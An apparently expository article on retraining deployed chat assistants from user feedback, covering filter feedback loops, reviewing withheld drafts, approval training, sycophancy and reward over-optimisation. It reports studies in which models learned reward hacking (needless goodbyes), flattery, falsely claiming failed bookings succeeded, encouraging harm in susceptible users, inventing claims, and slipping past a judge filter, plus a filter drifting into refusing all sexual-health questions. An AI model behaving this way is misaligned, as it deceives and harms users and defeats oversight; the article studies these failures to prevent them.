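A filter that blocks a whole topic when its estimated risk passes a threshold can alternate between blocking and allowing that topic if the operator retrains it only on replies that users saw. While the topic is blocked, the shown traffic contains no violations on it, so the retrained filter rates it as safe and lets it through. Violations then appear, and the next version blocks the topic again. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and notes that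 the jumps in the data this requires are common when people act on a threshold. If the operator instead labels every withheld draft as bad, the alternation stops, because each blocked draft becomes further evidence that the topic is dangerous.

That second outcome is wrong, and it is stable only in the sense that the model fits data it helped produce. Once the assistant declines all questions about sexual health, there are no more answers to judge, so retraining has no evidence that could lead it to answer them again.

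The best model by this theory's standard may still not be what users need. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the coin would land heads 70% of the time if forecasts had no effect on it. Retraining settles on a forecast of 72.2%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. A forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average loss, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. Low loss can therefore come partly from making people's behaviour easier to predict, which doesn't benefit them.

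### Evidence from predictive policing

Predictive policing software directs patrols using records of past crime, and the crimes officers record on those patrols influence its next prediction. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) with an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each of two areas in a city. Each day they drew a ball to choose which area the officer would patrol, then put it back. They added another ball of that colour if the officer found a crime.

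If patrols have a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second area, even though the first has almost half the crime. Patrols find crimes slightly more often in the second area, so the model sends more patrols there, and they find still more crimes.

Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded drug crime started with 609 and 379 balls, one for each past incident. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, in proportion to its estimated drug use, but its share in the simulations moved towards 100%.

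Crimes that residents report can weaken the loop, because they enter the records whether or not an officer is nearby. When reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which reduces the error to about three percentage points. This assumes people report crimes equally often everywhere. Appeals could similarly help a moderation system by adding information about replies that ordinary ratings can't cover, but people appeal more often about some topics than others.

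The operator can correct for how often officers visit each area. If they go to one area on 90% of days and the other on 10%, the operator drops 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. With this correction, the urn simulations appeared to converge on the correct shares. The researchers also ran tests in 300 simulated years on PredPol, a commercial program that several American cities used. Its predictions swung widely and missed the correct shares, but with the correction they fluctuated around those shares.

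In these simulations, patrols followed the program's advice in a simple way. The simulations show how a small difference can grow, but not how fast a language model would drift. The remedy also works only while officers sometimes visit both areas. If a filter withholds every draft of a certain kind, correcting the visible records can't make up for the missing drafts. But unlike a police force, which has no list of the crimes it failed to discover, the operator of a filter can read the drafts it withheld.

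### Recommenders and self-correcting loops

Recommendation systems create a milder version of the loop. A video site predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses this example to argue that retraining can correct itself even when the system's influence is strong.

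He supposes that the average watch time is a mixture of the video's real quality, $f^*$, and the current prediction, $f_t$. The weights $a$ and $b$ measure the strength of each. Training with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions then gives:

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\delta}$$

If quality has a weight of 0.1 and the prediction has a weight of $b = 0.9$, with no penalty, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, leaving about a tenth of the original error after 22 rounds. The feedback fades over the rounds, while quality moves the predictions in the same direction every time. If $b$ is 1.5, the predictions grow without limit, but a penalty of $\delta = 1$ reduces the multiplier to 0.75 and they settle again. The final predictions then rank the videos correctly, but the predicted watch times may be too high or too low.

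The result is a mathematical proof, with no measurements from a real site. It requires that every kind of video stays in the data. Low-ranked videos meet this requirement because they still get a few viewers, but withheld replies don't because nobody sees them.

The ranking can also be wrong if feedback is stronger for some topics than for others, which seems likely for a filter. Suppose quality contributes 0.1 to the outcome for each of two topics, and the feedback weight is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. By Hardt's formula, the predictions settle at 0.2 and 1.0, so the second topic appears five times better than the first although their quality is equal.

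Hardt extends the argument to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the source of the fresh data again shrinks by a tenth each round. The gap shrinks much more slowly if the operator keeps all the old data. If a tenth of the data added each round is then fresh, halving the gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

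These results are encouraging if the fresh data are good. But if all the fresh data have passed through the filter, the model converges on what the filter lets through. The argument for self-correction therefore depends on some reliable labels from outside the loop.

Each study described here covers part of the loop or a simplified version of it. None follows a deployed chat assistant through several rounds of training on filtered traffic, so the size of the effect in such an assistant is uncertain. Reviewing a random sample of withheld drafts would measure it for a particular assistant with modest effort.

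### Reviewing a random tenth of withheld replies

Each week, the hypothetical operator can draw 500 of the 5,000 withheld drafts at random and have moderators judge them against the content rules, without showing them to users. About 200 of the 500 will be acceptable, or 40%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the operator can conclude that the filter withheld between about 1,800 and 2,200 acceptable replies that week. Releasing the same 500 drafts to collect user ratings would have exposed users to about 300 violations.

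The operator should hide the filter's score from the moderators and mix the withheld drafts with shown ones, because a queue of only withheld drafts would reveal the filter's decision. For example, the operator might add 500 random drafts from the 95,000 that users saw, and the moderators might find five violations among them.

| | Drafts | Reviewed | Violations found | Weight of each label | Estimated violations |
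|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 5,000 | 500 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Shown | 95,000 | 500 | 5 | 190 | 950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 305 | | 3,950 |

Each label's weight is one divided by the draft's chance of selection. With these weights, an estimated 3.95% of drafts break the rules, close to the true 4%. The correction for policing applies the same principle, which survey statisticians have used since the 1950s.

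The estimate for shown replies is much less certain. Five violations in a sample of 500 are consistent with a weekly total of about 300 to 2,200, and one mistaken label changes the estimate by 190. The operator can improve the estimate by reviewing extra shown drafts that scored just below the filter's threshold, as long as it records how likely each draft was to be selected.

In training, the operator multiplies each label's loss by its weight so that the reviewed sample represents all the drafts. Large weights let a few labels dominate, so it may be sensible to cap the weights and accept a small bias. The operator should still use the uncapped weights to estimate how common violations are.

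Reweighting depends on two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls missing at random and strict overlap. Missing at random means that, among cases that look the same in the records, whether a case has a label doesn't depend on what its label would be. Strict overlap means that every kind of case has a real chance of being labeled. Labeling a random sample from each group meets both conditions, but moderators who choose the drafts that look interesting would probably violate the first.

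Ordinary moderation records often fail the second condition. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the kinds of cases people find very easy to reject may never appear in the labelled data. The paper therefore considers the usual assumption behind reweighting rarely reasonable for selective labels. If a filter withholds every draft containing a particular word, the shown traffic contains no such drafts to weight up.

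Nobody reviewed the other 4,500 withheld drafts. The operator should store them as unlabelled, since the filter's decision isn't a human judgement. The reviewed drafts give the model 300 correct examples of violations and 200 of acceptable replies. Using the filter's decisions as labels would have supplied ten times as many, but 2,000 would have been wrong, mostly on the same few subjects.

Unlabelled drafts can still help in training. Positive-unlabelled learning uses confirmed examples of one class, here violations, and a larger unlabelled set that may contain both classes. Its methods have to account for some violations being easier to find than others. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* compares this to illness, where a sick person's chance of seeing a doctor depends on money and the severity of the symptoms. Users likewise report a slur more readily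 than a subtle error in legal advice. The operator would have to estimate how likely users are to report each violation, but it knows the probability that a draft is selected for random review because it sets that probability itself.

The operator should reserve some of the reviewed drafts for evaluation and never train the model or the filter on them. Setting aside 100 of the 500 withheld drafts each week gives 1,000 after ten weeks. A held-out set taken only from moderated traffic would repeat the filter's mistakes, and a candidate that refused every question about sexual health could score very well on it.

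The operator also needs to check for answers that the model no longer drafts, because reviewing drafts can't reveal what is missing. It can keep a fixed list of 300 acceptable questions about sexual health, ask each candidate model all of them, run the answers through the filter, and count how many acceptable answers would reach the user. In the shrinking example, the first model would score about 150 and the second about 75. That drop is far too large to be due to chance, and the operator would see it before replacing the first model.

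### Why withheld drafts are worth keeping

Someone might object that these precautions waste the most useful data, and that a team that wants the model to stop writing violations should train on the withheld drafts first. The filter withholds 5% of the drafts, and those contain 75% of the violations. A moderator finds about 60 violations in 100 withheld drafts, but only about one in 100 shown replies.

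In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about four. The team therefore combined random samples with text that the current model scored as a likely violation and text that it was least certain about. With this approach, they found up to 22 times as many violations in rare categories and improved performance on some of them up to tenfold.

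The team had human annotators label the samples instead of treating a high score as a label, and auditors checked the annotators' work. For each category, the auditors took ten examples that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the model had scored as more likely than not to be violations. An audit of random examples would have revealed little, because an annotator who marked everything acceptable would miss every violation and still be right nearly every time (96% of the time on the invented assistant's drafts).

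Markov and colleagues also kept the random sample alongside the targeted ones, so that part of the data still resembled real traffic. The invented operator can likewise review its 500 random withheld drafts for measurement, then use its moderators' remaining time on high-scoring or uncertain drafts among the other 4,500. It can train on both sets once people have judged them.

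## Training a model to win its users' approval

Reviewing withheld drafts supplies labels that users never had a chance to give. A separate problem is that the model can influence the ratings users do give. A reply can earn a thumbs-up by solving the user's problem, flattering the user, or hiding a fault. The database records the same label in each case, so training makes all three kinds of reply more common. The same users then talk to the updated model and give the next round of ratings.

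### Why operators train on approval

Developers still have good reasons to use these ratings. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow the developer's guidelines and may not share users' priorities. Users also rate for free, and their requests are more varied than annotators' requests. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared 500 requests from the WildChat logs with 500 from Anthropic's annotated conversations and found that the WildChat requests differed more from one another in meaning.

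Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because people who left more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. If 30% of people normally return, 8% higher odds would correspond to 31.6%. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that earning more hearts makes people return, because people who already like the chatbot are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

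### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta tested this kind of training on users of its Meta AI chatbot. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and the chance that a user would react with a heart. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

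| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a 95% range of about 19% to 37%. The smaller rise is much less certain and could be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

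Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as about 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that the version with the largest weight on hearts became noticeably less helpful without becoming useless.

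The heart model predicted more hearts for farewells, because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, including to people who weren't leaving. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. This is reward hacking, behaviour that earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

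Han and colleagues considered a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance and reported visible reward hacking only at 0.3. But at 0.1, "bye" had already become nearly three times as common, and in one of their examples the model answers a greeting with a farewell.

Farewells explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Even if the word itself caused the extra hearts, its increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the rise must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

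A more cheerful tone may be a real improvement for someone who wants company, but it can also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user had stated a belief. Meta's heart model couldn't have corrected this because it was poor at telling true replies from false ones.

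### When flattery wins

Preference labels can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering a user ahead of accuracy or good judgement. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a person chose.

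*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies, whether or not people like them more on average. The paper connects this result to OpenAI's explanation that a behaviour regression came from giving too much weight to short-term signals.

The ideal solution from the first section shows why the highest scores matter. Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if a share $p$ of the starting model's replies are sycophantic, the share after training is:

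$$p' = \frac{p\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{sycophantic}\big]}{p\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{sycophantic}\big] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{honest}\big]}$$

Suppose a fifth of the replies to a prompt are flattering. Half of those delight the user and score 2, while the other half seem hollow and score 0, so the flattering replies average 1. Every honest reply scores 1.2.

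| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.25 | 75% |

Honest replies score higher on average, but training still favours flattery because the best flattering replies score higher than any honest reply. An operator who compared only the average ratings would expect training to favour honesty.

Other evidence suggests that preference training adds little to the sycophancy a model already has. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. The models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

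This is a useful correction to the common view that human preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. But it doesn't show that training on live approval is safe, because the models learned from prepared datasets and never from their own users' ratings. Much of the text they imitated earlier also came from larger, preference-trained models, which may have introduced some of the sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones on the researchers' internal measure of sycophancy. An operator should test the deployed model as well as the candidate, since the deployed model is probably somewhat sycophantic before anyone trains it on ratings.

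### Harm aimed at a few users

Meta ran one round of training for hearts and compared the results. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to test what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its users' approval. The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these labels with KTO, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process.

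| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Apparent success, since they couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky choice | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks so that users took the risk |
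| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The starting model rarely behaved badly in most of these settings, but a few rounds of training produced harmful behaviour. In one therapy conversation, the trained model encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to take medication from work and sell it.

Users would probably not all reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users rewarded sound advice, and only 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in the 2% and kept giving the others appropriate advice.

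The model could tell susceptible users from the rest because each conversation came with a profile, and the susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. To test whether it needed such obvious clues, the researchers replaced these descriptions with a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. With equal numbers of both groups, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When nothing in the opening distinguished the groups and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation, it made many mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

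The researchers' selection of examples may have amplified the minority's influence. If every susceptible user's conversation were among the top-rated sixteenth of conversations, 2% of the users would supply about a third of the positive examples. A real product could have a similar problem if a small group of devoted users leaves a large share of the ratings.

### Why tests and safeguards missed it

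Standard tests often failed to detect the change. The trained models' scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test were often no worse than the original model's. The difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. The test prompts were nothing like the conversations in which the model had learned to misbehave.

Checking random replies could miss it too. Suppose 5% of the 95,000 replies that the invented assistant shows each week give personal advice, and 2% of those go to susceptible users. If the model encourages harm in all of those, it gives 95 dangerous replies a week, but a random sample of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing none of them. It would be better to take the conversations with the highest ratings, send the candidate the same requests with different user profiles, and have people compare the replies.

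Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm during training by mixing in public safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the examples. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell, but the model did better on the standard tests. An operator who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

Next, they used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and discarded those it rated harmful. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

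In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge could see the failed booking and had instructions to treat hiding it as deception, but it still let many of these replies through. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that remained.

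### How much simulated users can show

All these users were language models instructed to reward particular behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the design are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky choices that reliably turn out well. Real ratings are also much rarer and less consistent than the simulated ones. Operators therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how likely their own assistants are to become manipulative, or how quickly.

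The researchers respond that their argument needs only a small minority of users who reward harmful replies. This is persuasive for flattery, since nearly everyone sometimes likes to hear that they are right. It is even stronger for the booking setting, where even a sensible user would thank an assistant for a booking that didn't exist. The researchers also saw harmful behaviour increase in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the result didn't depend on one small model.

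Newer experiments, also with simulated users, have found related problems. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its conversations with a mix of ordinary and biased users. They report that it became significantly less honest when only 10% of the users were biased. Their tests compared the model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, which may detect this kind of damage better than a general sycophancy test.

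In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials and rewarded them for increasing a simulated juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also became worse at recognising their own inventions. Training them to recognise invented claims fixed this, but the models used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

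Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion directly, whereas a thumbs-up rewards persuasion only when it also pleases the user. Their result supports the general mechanism but doesn't replicate Williams and colleagues' experiment. The best evidence from real users still comes from Meta, which found needless farewells and a loss of helpfulness rather than targeted manipulation. But Meta stopped after one training run and looked mainly at averages, which would hide harm to a small group.

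### Limiting what approval can buy

The simplest remedy is to give approval a low weight, as Meta did in its moderate version. But repeated updates can undo the effect of a low weight. If each round reaches the ideal solution, three rounds with the same reward model, each starting from the previous round's model, change the model as much as one round with $\beta$ a third as large. An operator that updates often should compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the deployed one.

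Developers can also use approval only to rank candidate training conversations and rely on annotators for the reward, as the team behind Meta's AI characters mainly did. Training would then reinforce a needless goodbye only if an annotator liked it. The ranking still affects what the model learns, because favouring popular conversations gives it more practice at companionship and less at converting units. The team's results don't show how much safer this is than training on approval directly.

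A hard limit on the other objectives would prevent the model from giving up helpfulness to get more hearts. In Meta's experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model didn't score replies to the prompts for hearts, so the only penalty for a needless goodbye in those replies was the one for moving away from the starting model. Han and colleagues suggest giving credit for hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, but they didn't test this.

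Suppose an ordinary answer to a greeting has a helpfulness score of 1.5 and a 2% predicted chance of getting a heart from the user, while a goodbye scores 0.4 and has a 4% chance. Training on hearts alone favours the goodbye. With a minimum helpfulness score of 1, the goodbye earns no credit. But scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so a single minimum would be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others. Requiring each reply to score at least as high as the deployed model's reply to the same prompt would be safer.

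A limit works only if the system that enforces it detects the bad behaviour, as the booking experiment showed. Wei and colleagues subtracted a penalty for every dishonest or coercive tactic that a judge model found. This cut the average number of tactics by more than half, but it also made the models less persuasive than they were without the penalty. Coercive language fell more than false or misleading claims did. Approval is likely to rise less under a good limit, because some of the extra approval came from behaviour the limit is meant to stop.

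### Waiting for the outcome

If an assistant falsely tells a user that their flight is booked, the user will be pleased until they reach the airport and learn that it isn't. If the operator waits a week and counts the reply as good only when the booking exists, the model gets no reward for the lie. Delayed outcomes work best when they record whether the assistant did what the user asked.

Retention is easy to collect but less suitable as an outcome. Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual replies. A user may leave because a friend recommended another product, or return because the assistant has made them dependent on it. Rewarding return visits would encourage that dependence.

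Training on longer conversations doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Williams and colleagues tried to train on the combined ratings of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and the model became no more harmful than it did with one or two turns. They expect better methods for training on long conversations to make manipulation more effective, since the model would have more time to influence the rater.

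### Learning from what users write next

Operators can learn what was wrong with a reply from a follow-up message, but not from a thumbs-down. Jin and colleagues estimated that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat retried a request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, while only about 1% expressed praise. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model use that feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory replies. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of original and rewritten replies, together with a summary of each user's past preferences.

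Like other comparisons, these pairs keep a user's earlier good mood from determining which reply is preferred. They also reward a specific correction instead of a pleasant ending. In a small study, ten people compared replies from the trained and original models and preferred the trained model's 72.6% of the time.

Most of the gain depended on removing poor examples. The method raised the win rate in an automated test by 23.4 percentage points when a reward model selected the better rewrites, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. This may help explain why the earlier work by Liu and colleagues found little benefit from users' remarks on realistic questions. Variety among users also mattered, since training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten.

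Training on follow-up messages can still make a model sycophantic, because users sometimes object to correct answers. If the model rewrites a correct answer to satisfy the user, DPO trains it to prefer the mistake. This risk is serious with current open models. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the three finished models abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user in 43% to 68% of cases. A reward model that also scores agreement highly might let such rewrites through.

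Jin and colleagues found that reliable feedback could improve accuracy. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out steps that people had already marked as wrong in solutions to math problems. After training on this feedback, the model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The experiment didn't include users who objected to correct steps. All the training used fixed datasets, so Jin and colleagues didn't test what would happen if the model kept learning from people responding to its latest version.

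An operator that wants to use follow-up messages should first separate requests about style or detail from disputes about facts. The user is the best judge of whether a letter is too formal, but someone else should check a disputed drug dose before the operator trains on the revised answer. The operator should also include objections it knows are wrong in the held-out set, so that it can reject a candidate that agrees with them more often than the deployed model does.

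## How often to update: once, in rounds or continuously

After deciding which feedback to trust, an operator has to choose whether to train on it once, in rounds or continuously. The choice depends on how quickly labels go out of date and how much time people need to check them.

### Why labels age

An update changes how the language model writes, so the reward model must then score replies unlike those it was trained on. Suppose users prefer longer replies, but only up to about 200 words. The first language model writes replies of 50 to 150 words, so a reward model trained on them learns that longer is better, which is true in that range. Training then pushes the language model towards 300 words, where the reward model still gives high scores to replies that people dislike.

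More labels on the old replies wouldn't help, because they would all confirm the rule. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that if a reward model can't represent human judgement exactly, the version that fits the old replies best is usually not the one that fits the new replies best, so training may miss the best language model even with unlimited labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) proposes adapting the reward model to the current model's replies during training, and reports faster training and better results on a separate test. But someone still has to judge a 300-word reply to find out that people dislike it.

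Labels can also become outdated while the model stays the same. An assistant that gains thousands of schoolchildren as users in September gets questions that its summer users never asked. A change to the content rules can make moderators' earlier rulings obsolete.

### How quickly Meta's labels aged

Nie and colleagues, the team behind Meta's AI characters, collected preference labels in batches and trained a new reward model after each batch on all the labels so far. They tested every reward model on every batch, including batches it had not been trained on. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the reward model picked the same reply as the annotator, for conversations that annotators read but did not take part in. Random guessing would score 50%.

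| Reward model trained on labels up to | 23 Sept 2024 batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The reward models' accuracy on later batches was between 55% and 62%, and it rose above 70% once the new batch was added to the training data. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy on later batches was 50% to 55%, which is close to guessing, and rose to between 63% and 67% after training on them.

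The September reward model's accuracy fell 15 points within a month but hardly any further over the next two. This suggests that each batch differed from the others in its own way, since accuracy should have kept falling if labels simply became outdated with time. Nie and colleagues also conclude that the batches captured fairly distinct preferences. The model, the characters and the conversations all changed between batches, and their effects can't be separated using the table. Some of the recovery may also come from similarities among comparisons collected in the same few weeks.

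The old labels still had some use. The December reward model scored 74.2% on the September batch, so learning from new labels did not lower its accuracy on old ones.

Any operator can run this test by checking how well the current reward model predicts new labels before adding them to the training data. A low score doesn't prove that the reward model is out of date, because comparisons also get harder as the language model improves and annotators have to choose between two good replies instead of a good one and a bad one. Bai and colleagues found that their final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between replies from their early models but only 67% of those from their latest ones, although it had trained on both.

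Prompts also become outdated. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In a live A/B test, the model trained on the newer prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth (how much people used the product if they used it at all) and 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how many people used it and on how many days).

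A prompt here includes the conversation so far, including replies from whichever model was running at the time, and language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns. In another experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that they could not earn reward, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Old conversations can therefore bring back habits that the operator has already trained away.

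### Training once

Training once is the cheapest schedule. Its main risk is over-optimisation, because nobody collects new labels to correct the reward model as the language model's replies change. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and also scored the replies with the large one. As training continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

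They saw the same pattern with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The judge's score then followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is a gain of 0.80 at $d = 2$, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 replies. Picking the best of 60,000 raises $d$ to 3.2 and cuts the gain to 0.53, even though the small reward model gives the chosen reply a higher score. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to 60,000, and they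 fit well. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve but moved much further from the starting model before reaching the peak.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. If a score is real quality plus unrelated noise of equal variance, and both follow a bell curve, half of any gain in the score is real. Quality would rise less than the score, but it would never fall. The fall must therefore come from another kind of error, such as a rule that works for ordinary replies but fails for extreme ones.

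More labels raised the peak and reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely improved on guessing. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but making four passes over the same labels instead of one made no difference. The artificial judge's labels contained no careless mistakes, so an operator using human labels would probably need more than 2,000.

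In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the judge's score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

How far training can safely go depends on the number of labels, though only weakly. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

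$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the operator allows. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, the operator wastes labels, and if it is much larger, the operator risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, so ten times as many labels allow only about 12% more gain. The formula fitted the experiments closely, with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters learning from as many as 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model again replaced the human judges.

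This result concerns comparisons chosen in advance, without knowledge of which replies were good. The limit does not directly apply to an operator that trains, collects labels on the improved model's replies and trains again, because each round compares better replies. This is an argument for saving part of the labelling budget for later rounds instead of spending it all at the start.

Training against an imperfect reward model can make quality rise and then fall, but some errors do no harm and others can lower quality from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every reply's true value. It still ranks replies perfectly, so selecting by its score does no harm. An operator that trains only once should therefore have people compare several saved versions from the run, because the reward model's score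 doesn't show where quality peaked or whether it rose at all.

### Training in rounds

Bai and colleagues adopted a weekly cycle because their reward model was least reliable among high-scoring replies, where it had few examples. Each week they trained the best language model they could and had crowdworkers compare its replies, which added examples in that range. They then trained new reward models on all the old and new comparisons, and used those reward models to train new language models from the original starting point.

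Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies more alike, and a labeller has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical replies. The team partly avoided this problem by deploying several saved versions of the model at once, from different stages of training and different weeks.

To check whether the benefit came only from having more data, they trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons of early replies. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among early replies, replies selected by a reward model, and replies from the weekly cycle. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. The experiment supports collecting labels in rounds, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from using newer replies and how much from using more varied ones.

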